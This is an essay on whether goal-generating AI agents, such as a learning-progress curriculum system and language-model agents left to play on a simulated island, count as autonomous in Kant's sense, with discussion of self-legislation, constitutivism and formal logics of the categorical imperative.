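# Kantian Autonomy, Constitutivism and AI Systems That Generate Their Own Goals

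## AI systems that generate their own goals

A goal-generating agent is an AI system that produces or selects the goals it then pursues. Most AI systems work on tasks that people set, as when a user types a request or an engineer writes a reward function that gives points for winning a game. A goal-generating agent does part of this task-setting itself. Researchers also call such agents "autotelic", from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). They built the first ones mainly as robots that practised motor skills, and more recent ones around language models.

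People often call these systems autonomous, a word whose Greek roots mean "self" and "law". In Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, autonomy is the will's being a law to itself, independently of any object it wants. Whether a machine that picks its own goals governs itself depends partly on how it picks them and partly on what self-government requires. Two systems make good test cases because they pick goals in very different ways. One is a learning agent that chooses what to practise by measuring its own improvement. The other is a language-model agent that researchers left on a simulated island with no task.

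### How the goal-generation loop works

Engineers mean less by "goal" than ordinary speakers do, who use the word for something a person wants. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact representation of a target, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has reached it. For a robot arm, the representation might be the coordinates of a spot on a table, and the function could return 1 when a cube lies within a centimetre of that spot and 0 otherwise.

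Some AI research borrows a definition from psychology, on which an organism is "committed" to approaching its goal. In software, this commitment means that the representation of the goal is one of the inputs to the policy, the function that selects the next action, so a different goal produces different behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) adds that goals combine with new knowledge. If experimenters move the water in a maze and a rat stops running to the old place, Abel and Ho count that as evidence of a goal and not a habit. A system can have goals in all these respects without willing anything.

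The agents that Colas and colleagues survey learn by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. The program starts with an empty memory, an untrained policy (the rule that selects its actions), a space of possible goals and a procedure for drawing goals from it. It observes the state of the world and draws a goal. If the program controls a robot arm, for example, the goal might be to move a cube to a certain spot. The policy then controls the arm for one attempt, and the program stores what happened.

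The goal-achievement function then checks the stored attempt and issues a reward, so the training signal comes from the system itself rather than from an outside task. Many designs also learn from failures. If the arm pushed the cube to the wrong spot, the program can relabel the attempt as a success at pushing it to that spot. Finally, the program updates the policy to make successful behaviour more likely, updates the procedure for drawing goals to reflect how earlier attempts went, and starts the loop again.

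Systems differ in how much they learn about goals. An agent could learn how to represent them, which ones are possible, how to divide its practice among them, and how to recognise success. Colas and colleagues call a system autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when engineers supply everything else. Few systems also invent new goals. IMAGINE does so by finding templates in the goal sentences it already has and recombining them into new ones. Most others select goals only from a range that engineers fixed in advance or that past experience has covered.

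The label also depends on what one counts as part of the agent. At the start of each training episode, a game-playing program named Agent57 selects a parameter that balances two kinds of reward. Its designers presented the selecting mechanism as part of the training process, separate from the agent, and never mentioned goals. Colas and colleagues point out that if one treats the parameter as a goal and the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 "becomes autotelic". This is a reasonable way to organise a literature, but the program is the same under both descriptions, which is a reason to be wary of inferring self-government from the fact that a system "selects its own goals".

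### Choosing goals by learning progress

A learner that draws its goals at random can waste most of its practice. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in Little-Zoo, a small text world in which an agent grasps objects, grows plants and raises animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a scene, and most combinations are impossible. For example, the agent cannot raise a lion in a scene without water, because raising a lion depends on plants, which need water. The researchers kept the natural proportions, so 80% of the goals in their experiments were impossible, and these goals were not marked as such.

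Their method, MAGELLAN, steers practice towards goals on which the agent's competence is changing. Write C(g) for the estimated probability that the agent succeeds at goal g. The absolute learning progress on g is

ALP(g) = | C(g) now − C(g) earlier |

To get these estimates, the researchers trained a second copy of the agent's language model to predict success from recent outcomes and kept older versions of this predictor for comparison. The program then draws a share of its goals uniformly at random, starting at 100% and falling to 20%, and draws the rest with probability proportional to their learning progress.

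Suppose there are only three goals and the random fraction has reached 20%. The competence figures below are invented for illustration.

| Goal | Competence earlier | Competence now | Learning progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object (mastered) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 6.7% |
| Grow a plant (improving) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 86.7% |
| Grow a lion without water (impossible) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.7% |

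The improving goal has all the learning progress, so it gets all of the 80% that follows the rule, plus a third of the random 20%. The rule does not distinguish the mastered goal from the impossible one, because performance is not changing on either. Suppose that while the agent practises with plants, its grasping slips from 0.98 to 0.88. The absolute value turns this loss into progress of 0.10, so the chance of practising grasping rises to about 27% and the chance for plants drops to about 67%. Engineers use the absolute value to send the agent back to skills it is losing.

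In a test with 25,000 goals and 500,000 practice episodes, this rule worked well. MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category of goal without experts grouping the goals beforehand. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) describes CURIOUS, which applies the same idea in robotics. CURIOUS learns to move cubes with a robotic arm, and it uses its absolute learning progress on several families of goals to set the probability of choosing each one. Other designers select goals by difficulty instead, as in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026).

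The agent's own record determines which goal comes next, and no engineer chooses goals during training. But Gaven and colleagues decided that a goal is worth practising when the agent's competence at it is changing. They also wrote the list of instructions, the test of success and the schedule for random draws, and they chose the overall aim of maximising the average success rate across the whole goal space. The agent estimates the quantities in the formula but cannot revise the formula itself.

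In one of their experiments, they stopped training every 50,000 episodes and replaced all the goals with unseen ones. If the agent had been improving at raising carnivores, it went on to practice the new carnivore goals, because the predictor had grouped them with the old ones. Nothing in the design keeps the agent pursuing a particular goal once it stops making progress on it.

### Thirty hours on an island

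The second test case has no such formula. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave control of a body in a simulated world to an off-the-shelf coding assistant, Claude Code running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7. They call the combination of assistant, body and memory files Eko.

The island has platforms of various heights, the tallest of which is the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko reads a text list of every object's position, size and colour instead of seeing images. It acts through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw, and receives no score for what it does. The researchers made hard enough impacts from the rock produce extra cubes, to see whether agents would discover this.

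Thirteen agents ran for thirty hours each. Every hour, the researchers' software wiped the conversation and restored the island to its starting state, keeping only the agent's folder of files, which included one file for past events and another for knowledge and techniques. Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the model ended its turn, the software sent a message asking it not to stop and to "continue doing whatever you want to do". The researchers used the resets because, without them, agents grew less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The agents' persistence was therefore partly due to the software around the model.

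The agents had no task, but their system prompt instructed them to embody the character described in a file named SOUL.md. The file includes the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." It also describes the agent as loving to explore and learn new things. The agents may have explored only because this file described them as explorers.

To check this, Cloos and colleagues did five further runs in which they removed SOUL.md and cut their additions to the system prompt down to the locations of the workspace and the world's interface. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. That counts against the suspicion, but five runs could easily miss a moderate effect, especially when the comparison relies on a language model checking the agents' notes against a fixed list of activities. The templates for the memory files also stayed in place. These include instructions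 to record techniques, mistakes and hypotheses, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which encourages the agent to experiment.

Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Five agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, all with SOUL.md, and both groups did far less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. The island and the persona file stayed the same, and only the model and the coding software that came with it changed, so the variety on the island probably owes more to how Anthropic trained Claude than to anything in the instructions.

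Having "no task" is a matter of degree. *TerraLingua* (2026) studied populations of language-model agents. Its default prompt told each agent that it had "no set goal" and was free to choose, then listed options ranging from exploring and cooperating to fighting. Eko's prompts included no such list, but inviting a system to do whatever it wants is still a kind of instruction.

The thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents started from identical conditions but did different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Four stacked towers of ten or more blocks. Agent 9 spelled out its name in 31 cubes. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a stone heart as a memorial to the ring, and it later set up ten cubes as pins and bowled the rock at them. Agent 12 never climbed anything. It used the cubes to draw figures on the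 ground, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, and checked a list of its earlier ones before starting a new one. Some agents ran physical experiments, and one cancelled its own juggling record after an audit. At times, some did nothing except answer each automatic message with a full stop.

Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour shows four signatures of play described in people and animals: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. A sceptic will object that the model's training data included thousands of human descriptions of bowling and memorials, and that the model is reproducing them. The researchers reply that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents acquired knowledge of a world that did not exist during training, and this knowledge later proved useful.

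They have good evidence for that. They compared the thirteen agents, after their thirty hours, with thirteen otherwise identical agents whose memory files were blank. Each agent had one hour in a fresh copy of the island and, for the first time, an assigned goal. When the goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible, 8 of the 13 experienced agents and 2 of the 13 newcomers built more than two. (The twelve original cubes are enough for only two, so a third requires the trick with the rock.) The best experienced agent built 16 and the best newcomer 6. When the goal was to get objects onto the Spire, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the newcomers 3.5. Three of the experienced agents and more than half of the newcomers failed to throw a block onto the Spire from below.

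The two groups scored about the same on the fourth goal, building the tallest single tower, but two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer. This seems to be partly because of what they had written in their notes. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was unreliable and that one should throw them into position. When the researchers erased this false belief, agent 7 built taller towers. When they erased agent 2's true beliefs about the rock, it went from building about six towers to two.

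The model's weights never changed, so whatever the agents learned must have been stored in those text files. Six agents discovered that a block thrown mid-jump flies much higher, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed. An AI coding tool had added that behaviour while writing the program.

These tests show that the agents gained usable knowledge from undirected activity. They do not explain why an agent took up bowling in the first place, which was the sceptic's other point. Cloos and colleagues say their account covers only behaviour. They leave open whether the agents enjoy anything or feel absorbed in it, and they do not identify the internal mechanisms behind the behaviour or explain how these arose.

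### Autonomy in engineering and in philosophy

Both systems count as autonomous fairly easily by the usual standards of computer science. *Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) sets out a hierarchy of three tiers: objects; agents, which are objects with goals; and autonomous agents, which are agents with motivations. An autonomous agent's goals come "from within" rather than from other agents. They arise from motivations that are "non-derivative", meaning that they don't come from any further goal. A later version defines a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead the agent to generate or adopt goals and that affects how it then reasons or behaves, and it requires only one motivation for autonomy.

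MAGELLAN meets this definition if its preference for learning progress counts as a motivation, and Eko meets it if a trained tendency to explore does. The definition doesn't restrict where the motivation comes from, so goals count as coming from within the system even if an engineer installed the motivation that produces them.

Other definitions in the field emphasize freedom from supervision. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) collect several of these, including one on which an autonomous system acts "in pursuit of its own agenda" and another that measures autonomy by how little a machine depends on its operator. They object that all of these describe independence rather than autonomy. In their view, a child who insists that 2 + 2 = 5 and calls this an autonomous choice has misunderstood the word, because an autonomous choice must have a rational basis.

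They also argue that a truly autonomous machine could not act unethically. On their account, an action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it, reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and ethical principles are simply conditions of coherence. The last premise is the most doubtful, since a thief's reasons for stealing can seem coherent. But the distinction between independence and self-government holds even if that premise is false.

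Hooker and Kim also distinguish action from mere behaviour. Both have causal explanations, but an action can also be explained by reasons that one can plausibly attribute to the agent. A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation. When MAGELLAN turns to growing plants, there is a good reason for the choice, since practice brings the most improvement there, but that reason belongs to Gaven and colleagues, and the program contains only the number that stands in for it. Eko is harder to classify. Before its first game of basketball, agent 9 produced the sentence "I want to try something I've never done", which has the form of a reason, but one cannot tell from the transcript whether it explains what the agent did next or merely accompanies it.

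Kant's idea of self-legislation concerns the principles of one's actions, as Yamada (2025) reports in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, and principles differ from goals. Some writers nevertheless join the two senses of autonomy. Yamada calls it weak autonomy when a system chooses the means to goals that others have set, and strong autonomy when it sets its own goals and values, and places self-legislation under strong autonomy. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig likewise ties autonomy to the choice of final goals.

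Kant distinguishes ends from maxims, and neither is the same as an engineer's goal. An end is an object of free choice whose representation moves a rational being to act to bring it about. An engineer's goal also involves a representation that changes behaviour, but its definition doesn't include free choice. A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts, typically of the form "I will do this act for this end in these circumstances". Two students may share the end of passing an exam while one acts on a maxim of studying when she has fallen behind and the other on a maxim of copying when nobody is looking. A list of a system's goals therefore leaves out maxims.

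Kant uses "inclination" for any habitual sensible desire, wherever it comes from, so a love of puzzles counts as well as a taste for sugar. The nearest counterpart in a goal-generating agent is the built-in drive towards novelty or progress, the same drive that Luck and d'Inverno's definition treats as the source of autonomy.

More recent philosophers have looked for the basis of self-government in the nature of action. Constitutivism is the view that some norms bind agents because following them, or having a certain aim, is part of what it is to act. Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas have each defended a version, but they disagree about what the norm or aim is. If action has such an aim, agents don't choose it, because choosing is itself an action and so already has that aim. A machine could then select all its goals and still lack the aim that would make it an agent.

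## Kant's autonomy of the will

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a short book in which he looks for the basic principle of morality, Kant defines autonomy as the will's being a law to itself independently of any object it wants (4:440, the volume and page in the standard German edition). The definition concerns where the will gets its law, not how it chooses goals. Because the law must be independent of any object the will wants, the definition rules out the account of self-government many people would give first, that you govern yourself when you pursue what you really want.

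### From the good will to the form of law

Kant believed that ordinary moral thinking already commits people to this idea. Schaab's *Kant on Autonomy of the Will* reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. Only a good will is good without limitation. Wit, confidence and happiness are good only in someone who has a good will.
2. Human beings also have inclinations, which can pull the other way, so what a good will would do appears to them as duty.
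3. Two people can do the same thing for the same purpose, one from duty and the other from inclination, and only the one who acts from duty shows a good will.
4. The moral worth of an action therefore lies in its maxim and not in its purpose.
5. An object can move the will only through an inclination towards it, so a will that acts from duty does not take its principle from any object.
6. Duty implies a law. With every principle that depends on an object gone, all that remains to guide the will is that its maxim should have the form of a law.
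7. So one ought to act only on maxims that one could at the same time will as universal laws.

The conclusion is the categorical imperative. A will that can follow it chooses its maxims by a law that does not depend on what the will wants, and so is autonomous by definition.

Kant supports the claim about moral worth by comparing two men who both aim to relieve suffering. One helps people because their suffering pains him, while the other has lost all such feeling through grief and helps because it is his duty. Kant calls the first man's conduct "amiable" but finds true moral worth only in the second's. Many readers object that we don't think better of people who help their friends out of duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant's defenders reply that a good person can have all the usual feelings, as long as duty would have been enough to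 move her without them.

The claim that objects move us only through inclination is easier to deny, and more of Kant's argument depends on it. The twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross agreed with Kant that duties bind us whatever we want. But he thought the nature of things simply requires some acts, and that we can see this and act on it. If Ross is right, morality can be unconditional without the will being a law to itself. Kant has to say that the character of an act, like its purpose, lies outside the agent's deliberation and so can't determine a good will directly. Someone who rejects this will reject Kant's argument before it reaches autonomy.

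Even if every step holds, the argument shows only what the principle of morality must be if morality is not an illusion. Kant waits until the last part of the book to address whether that principle binds us.

### The false promise

At 4:422 Kant applies the test to a man who needs money. The man knows he can't repay a loan, and also that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it. His maxim is roughly "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, though I know I never will."

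The political philosopher John Rawls broke the test down into four steps, which Bernstein (2023) sets out in *Autonomy and Objective Moral Constructivism*. First, the man states his maxim, including the circumstances, the act and the end. Second, he generalises it, so that everyone in those circumstances is to make a false promise. Third, he imagines that everyone always does so, as if by a law of nature. Fourth, he adds this law to the existing laws of nature and works out what the world would be like once it had settled down. People remember the past, so everyone would know that those in need of money promise falsely, and nobody would lend on a promise. The man can't rationally intend to get money by a false promise in that world, so he may not act on his maxim in the actual world.

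There was nothing wrong with his goal of getting money. If he had sold his bicycle to get it, he would have had the same goal but acted on a maxim that passes the test. Outward behaviour is not enough to identify a maxim either. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper behaves as an honest person would, but his maxim is one of self-interest.

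Goal-generating agents are hard to test for this reason. An observer could describe MAGELLAN's rule for choosing goals as a maxim ("when I am improving at something, I will practise it in order to succeed more often"), and that maxim would pass easily, but the program itself doesn't represent any principle that it could consider and reject. Eko, the agent on the island, produces sentences that look more like maxims, but when it went bowling it could have been acting on any of several principles or on none.

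### A free will and a will under moral laws

In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant claims that "a free will and a will under moral laws are one and the same" (4:447). He argues that the will is a kind of cause, because it makes things happen, and that causes operate according to laws. A free will can act without being determined by "alien causes", including a person's own desires. But it can't be lawless, or it would not be a cause, so it must have a law of its own. If that law does not depend on the objects of desire, it can only be the requirement that maxims have the form of law, which is the moral law. Conversely, a will that can follow the moral law can act independently of inclination, and so is free. The Kant scholar Henry Allison named this mutual implication between freedom and the moral law the "reciprocity thesis".

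A will is "under moral laws" if it is subject to them, whether or not it obeys them. The man who borrows on a false promise is as free as the one who sells his bicycle, and Kant says that even the most hardened scoundrel is conscious of the law as he breaks it. The thesis is that a will is free if and only if it is morally obligated, which does not prove that anyone is free.

Kant would deny that a free will could adopt some peculiar law of its own, such as always building the tallest tower it can. He would say that a tower is an object, and that a will which takes its principle from an object lets that object determine it. This reply rests on the same claim as the earlier argument, that objects move us only through inclination, so the reciprocity thesis is no stronger than that argument at this point.

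As Schaab points out, autonomy is several things at once. It is a metaphysical property, the will's independence of outside causes. For beings who can fail to live up to it, it is also a principle they ought to follow. It also requires a psychological capacity to recognise the law and be moved by it, which in human beings takes the form of a feeling Kant calls respect.

### Could I repeal my own law?

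Kant also writes that the will must "be viewed as self-legislating" and is subject to the law for just that reason (4:431). This looks paradoxical. If I make the law, I can presumably repeal it, and a law I can repeal whenever it gets in my way does not bind me. If I can't repeal it and could not have made a different one, it is unclear in what sense I made it. Bertea (2023), in *Is the autonomy of the will a paradoxical idea?*, describes this as a choice between arbitrariness and subjection to an outside standard.

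Terry Pinkard, a historian of German philosophy, adds a regress argument. To impose a principle on myself, I need a reason. If I already have one, I am under a requirement that I did not impose, and if I have none, my choice of law is arbitrary. Writers in the Hegelian tradition call this the "Kantian paradox", and many conclude that no will can give itself a law without other people.

Kantians have responded to this problem in several ways. Kant distinguishes the author of a law's content from the author of its binding force, and he seems to have thought that the moral law's content has no author. If so, I can't make lying permissible by decree, but the law might still bind me only because I enacted it. Others say that the "self" in self-legislation is the reason that all rational beings share, not the individual. This makes the law less arbitrary, but it also makes it harder to see how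 anyone legislates, because a timeless and impersonal faculty does not perform acts.

Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019) argue in *Autonomy Without Paradox* that all these repairs address a claim Kant never made. They distinguish the Moral Law from moral laws. The Moral Law is the supreme principle, which human beings encounter as the categorical imperative. Moral laws are substantive requirements, such as to promote other people's happiness and not to lie, and we reach them by applying the Moral Law to maxims. On their reading, Kant's talk of self-legislation is only about these substantive laws. Nobody legislates the Moral Law, ourselves included. It is a basic principle of practical reason and needs no enacting, just as the principle of non-contradiction needs none as a basic principle of thought.

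Kleingeld and Willaschek have some good textual evidence. Kant says that the principle of autonomy "commands" autonomy, which would be odd if autonomy created the principle. He uses the word "self-legislating" only once in the *Groundwork*. And when he finally asks why the categorical imperative binds us, he does not appeal to self-legislation, although one would expect him to. The evidence is not conclusive, because at 4:444 Kant says that the will of every rational being imposes a law on itself, and he seems to mean the supreme principle. Kleingeld and Willaschek reply that imposing a law on yourself may just mean accepting its authority, as you do when you submit to a law that somebody else wrote.

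The same paradox might seem to arise for particular moral laws, such as the ban on lying, because they are supposed to be unconditional too. Kleingeld and Willaschek answer that we give these laws only in a thought experiment. Kant tells us to act *as if* we were giving universal laws through our maxims. I imagine that my maxim becomes a law for everyone and ask whether I can still will it without contradiction. The result binds me because of the supreme principle behind the test, not because I ran the test, so I can't cancel it by changing my mind. The laws are still my own in the sense that they come from a principle of my own reason.

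This seems to me the simplest solution, but it makes autonomy less appealing. Much of the appeal was the idea that the will is subject to nobody else, and on this reading the will is subject to a principle that it did not make and that has no further justification. Kleingeld and Willaschek accept this, pointing out that Kant himself says the Moral Law neither needs nor can have a justifying ground.

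Bernstein objects that Kleingeld and Willaschek's position is not new. They describe a debate in which everyone assumes that the supreme principle needs a source, either in our own legislation or in something outside us, but Rawls, in lectures published in 2000, treated the principle as belonging to practical reason itself and held that we regard ourselves as legislating the body of particular duties. Bernstein also accuses them of conflating the question of what gives the Moral Law its validity with the question of what moral obligation is. For Kant, obligation is the relation of an imperfect will to the law. A perfectly good will would follow the same law without being under any obligation, so an account of the law's validity is not enough to explain obligation. That also requires an account of human motivation and freedom.

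In *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, Kleingeld (2023) replies that she and Willaschek had discussed Rawls's own moral theory, not criticised his reading of Kant, and that she welcomes his agreement. One set of lectures does not show that the reading they called usual was uncommon. She and Rawls still differ, because he played down the claim that the Moral Law is a priori (valid independently of experience), which she regards as essential. On obligation, she says that she and Willaschek asked a narrower question, whether Kant derives the law's force from an act of self-legislation, which one can answer without a full theory of motivation. Bernstein's criticism weakens their claim to originality more than their interpretation, since she doesn't dispute their main thesis about Kant's texts.

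Constitutivists offer a different solution to the paradox. They say that one must follow the moral law, or at least try to, in order to will anything at all. Korsgaard compares this to building a house. Someone who leaves holes in the roof is building a house badly, by a standard that belongs to the activity, while someone who is not even trying to put up a shelter is doing something else. Bertea applies this idea to the paradox, using the term "constitutive will" for the dispositions that make a person capable of action. Norms that arise from the constitutive will are not impositions, because they come from the agent's own will. But they are not optional, because nobody chose these dispositions and nobody can discard them and remain an agent.

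Bertea admits that this works only if one already accepts a constitutivist theory of action. It also faces a difficulty as an account of Kant. Kleingeld cites a footnote in Kant's *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), which says that the most rational being in the world might have no inkling of the moral law and still act on reasons, working out how best to satisfy its inclinations. If such a being is possible, recognising the moral law would be a condition only of acting in ways that can be morally good or evil, not of acting in general. A constitutivist can respond that Kant was wrong about this, but then needs an independent argument.

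### Machines that test their own maxims

Hooker and Kim base their claim that a truly autonomous machine could not act unethically on a version of Kant's test. Instead of maxims, they use "action plans", which are conditional decisions, such as deciding to cross the street if I want to catch a bus, the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. They argue that whoever acts for a reason must accept it as a reason for anyone in the same position. Suppose someone lies because deceiving people is convenient. If everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer deceive. So the liar both adopts the policy for everyone and rejects it. Hooker and Kim hold that incoherent reasons can't explain an action, so they regard a convenient lie as a malfunction, rather like a hiccup.

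The inference from incoherence to the absence of any explanation fails. "It was convenient to deceive her" explains a lie very well, even if it could not serve as everyone's reason, but it does not justify the lie. Kant would also have rejected the conclusion. As Kleingeld notes, he repeatedly speaks of actions contrary to duty and of evil maxims, and he assumes that people reason from them. A machine with autonomy in Kant's sense could therefore be evil, though it would know that it ought not to be.

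Hooker and Kim suggest that engineers might train a neural network to produce reasons for its output and then apply ethical tests to those reasons. Logicians have since worked on the testing part. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented the categorical imperative in Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs. Singh started from a logic of obligation that other researchers had already put into Isabelle and added about a hundred lines. A maxim M consists of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G, and the main definitions, for an agent s, are these:

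- s wills M: in every possible world where C holds, s does A.
- M is effective for s: in every possible world, G comes about if and only if s wills M.
- M is not universalizable: if everyone wills M, then M is not effective for s.

Singh then added an axiom prohibiting every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. "Well-formed" excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh found that the axiom leads to contradictions without this restriction.

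This follows Korsgaard's reading of the test, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted the maxim. On an older reading, a maxim fails only if the act itself would become impossible. That rules out false promises, because promising depends on trust, but it doesn't rule out killing, which would still be possible if everyone did it.

Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited, on the assumption that nobody believes a statement if everyone utters it falsely. It also proved that joking is permissible, because a joke can succeed without anyone believing it. In the well-known case of the murderer who comes to the door asking for your friend, it proved that you may lie. Korsgaard argues for the same conclusion, and Singh had supplied several assumptions from her argument. According to a comment in the code, the proof didn't use them because they were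 too weak to produce a prohibition.

Singh defines willing only as doing A whenever C holds, without reference to the agent's goal. By this definition, a thermostat wills to switch on the heating when the room is cold. The definition also can't distinguish the sympathetic helper from the dutiful one, or the shopkeeper who is honest for the sake of business from one who is honest on principle.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, April 2026) presents a richer system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. It has separate symbols for doing something, willing something, causing something and doing one thing for the sake of another. Its rules for willing include consistency (an agent who wills something does not will its opposite) and closure (an agent who wills something wills what follows from it). Under another rule, an agent who acts for a purpose takes the act to be a cause of that purpose.

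In Olson's version of the false promise example, Karli wants money to travel and is thinking of falsely promising Jan that she will pay her back. The corresponding universal law is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. Olson adds three background facts: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. Karli can't consistently will both her maxim and the universal law, because she would be willing that her promise gets her the money and also willing a world where it would not. The maxim is therefore impermissible.

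The contradiction is now between two things that Karli wills, which is closer to Kant than Singh's test of effectiveness. Olson can also derive a looser kind of duty. If Karli never helps anyone so that she can have more leisure, then under the universal law nobody would help her. Olson assumes that no human being survives without some help, and Karli must be alive to will anything, so she would be willing both that she is alive and that she is not. This conflicts with a condition of willing anything at all, not with her particular purpose, so it yields a duty to help sometimes rather than on every occasion.

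The argument depends heavily on the background facts. Taken literally, the third one means that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust. Since our world contains at least one liar, Olson's rules would then seem to make honest promises to repay impermissible too, because they would also fail to bring in money. Olson recognises that promising survives the occasional breach, and that the logic needs ways to express "few" and "most".

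Neither system produces the maxims it tests, and the verdict can depend entirely on how someone words them. In Olson's example, murdering Jan might pass under the true description "destroying a collection of cells". Singh mentions critics who say Kant's test condemns a man who marries a man, because if all men did so, there would be no more children. The usual reply is that his maxim is to marry the person he loves, which passes. Choosing the right description requires understanding why people marry, and a person has to supply that understanding. Rawls, who set the test out as a procedure, warned against expecting it to deliver correct judgments mechanically: "There is no such algorithm, and Kant knows this."

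Whether running the test counts as legislating depends on what legislating involves. If Kleingeld and Willaschek are right, people don't literally enact moral laws either. They imagine their maxims as laws and look for a contradiction, and Olson's proof has the same structure. This would remove one reason for denying that a machine could legislate, namely that it can't literally enact moral laws.

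But Kant addresses his principle to someone who is deciding what to do. A historian can test whether Napoleon's maxims are universalizable without giving herself a law. Isabelle likewise gives itself no law when it checks maxims, because it does not act on them and nothing it does afterwards depends on the result.

One could close this gap by connecting such a test to a goal-generating agent. Suppose that Eko had to write down a maxim before each new project, submit it to Olson's logic and abandon the project if the maxim failed. The verdicts would then govern its conduct, but that conduct might only conform to duty, like the shopkeeper's. Kant also requires that the agent recognise the law's authority and act on it for that reason. Singh's experiments suggest how far a formal test is from this. Before adding the categorical imperative as an axiom, Singh used a counterexample finder to confirm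 that it does not follow from the underlying logic of obligation. Isabelle can derive obligations with or without the axiom, and an engineer could replace it with a different one. For Kant the principle belongs to practical reason itself, so a being that has practical reason in his full sense can break the law but can't have it removed. Hooker and Kim would answer that nature and society install our reasons too.

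## The capacity to set ends

Kant holds that the power to set oneself an end, any end at all, distinguishes humanity from the animals, though he does not call the choice of ends autonomy (*The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, 6:392, the second half of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, 1797). In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) he calls the development of this power "culture", by which a rational being becomes fit to pursue whatever ends it chooses (5:431). On Vaccarino Bremner's reading in *Culture and the Unity of Kant's Critique of Judgment* (2022), culture in this sense links nature to freedom. So a being that sets its own ends has gone beyond instinct, but Kant seems to give conflicting answers on whether it must also be autonomous.

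### What setting an end involves

Kant says that other people can force me to do things but can't force me to have an end (6:381). A gunman can make me dig a hole, but he can't make digging it my purpose. Having an end is "an act of the freedom of the agent" and not an effect of nature (6:385). Inclinations suggest most of our ends, but Kant says in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793) that an inclination moves a free will only when the person has made it part of her maxim. If he is right, an engineer can install a target in a machine but can't install an end. This doesn't prove that machines have no ends, since a machine might make an installed target its own purpose, as children do with some of the tastes their parents give them.

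Setting an end also seems to require thinking that it is worth pursuing. Korsgaard's *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021) restates an argument she first published in 1986. It starts from the premise that rational beings can't decide to pursue something unless they take it to be good. Most of our ends are just things we happen to want, and wanting a thing does not make it good. So when we treat our ends as good, we treat our rational choice as able to confer value on them, and we thereby value ourselves. A smoker who lights up while calling it a filthy habit looks like a counterexample to the first premise. Korsgaard could answer that he sees some good in smoking, such as relief, but that would make the premise very weak.

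Finally, a person's ends have to fit together. Someone who wants to raise children, write a book and sail around the world will have to rank these ends or pursue them in turn. According to *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* (Kahn, 2013), humanity in Kant's lectures on anthropology includes skill in pursuing arbitrary ends and the ability to compare one's ends and organise them into a whole, which Kant calls happiness. ("RGV" abbreviates the German title of the *Religion*.)

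### How reason sets optional ends

Kant thinks morality requires everyone to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. Most other ends, such as learning Italian, are optional, and reason's role in choosing them is not obvious. Followers of David Hume would say that desire determines the end and reason only supplies facts and means. In *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, the Kant scholar Andrews Reath argues that reason contributes both to evaluating an end and to committing oneself to it.

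His account of evaluation develops an idea from the philosopher Thomas Hill. Suppose Ana is thinking of giving her evenings to the piano. Besides measuring how much she wants to play, she has to ask whether her reasons will survive her own criticism, now and in later years, and whether she will be satisfied with what this choice makes of her. She should also give some weight to whether other people can see the point of it, even if they would never choose it for themselves. These requirements concern how she deliberates and do not favour the piano over, say, gardening.

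Reath claims that a good reason for an end just is a consideration that people would count as a reason after reflecting in this way, which is a stronger claim than that such reflection helps people notice good reasons. Someone who believes in independent facts about value will object that the account is circular. Ana can be satisfied with a life of piano only if playing is worth the time, so she seems to need a standard of worth before she begins. Reath answers by describing how standards could develop. Something about playing attracts Ana, and because she is rational, the attraction strikes her as an apparent reason. She can then correct this first impression by reflecting. He thinks the requirements on deliberation make her later verdict a correction and not merely a different reaction. He admits that arguing for this is "a tall order", and his answer still won't satisfy a critic who wants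 to know what gives those requirements their authority.

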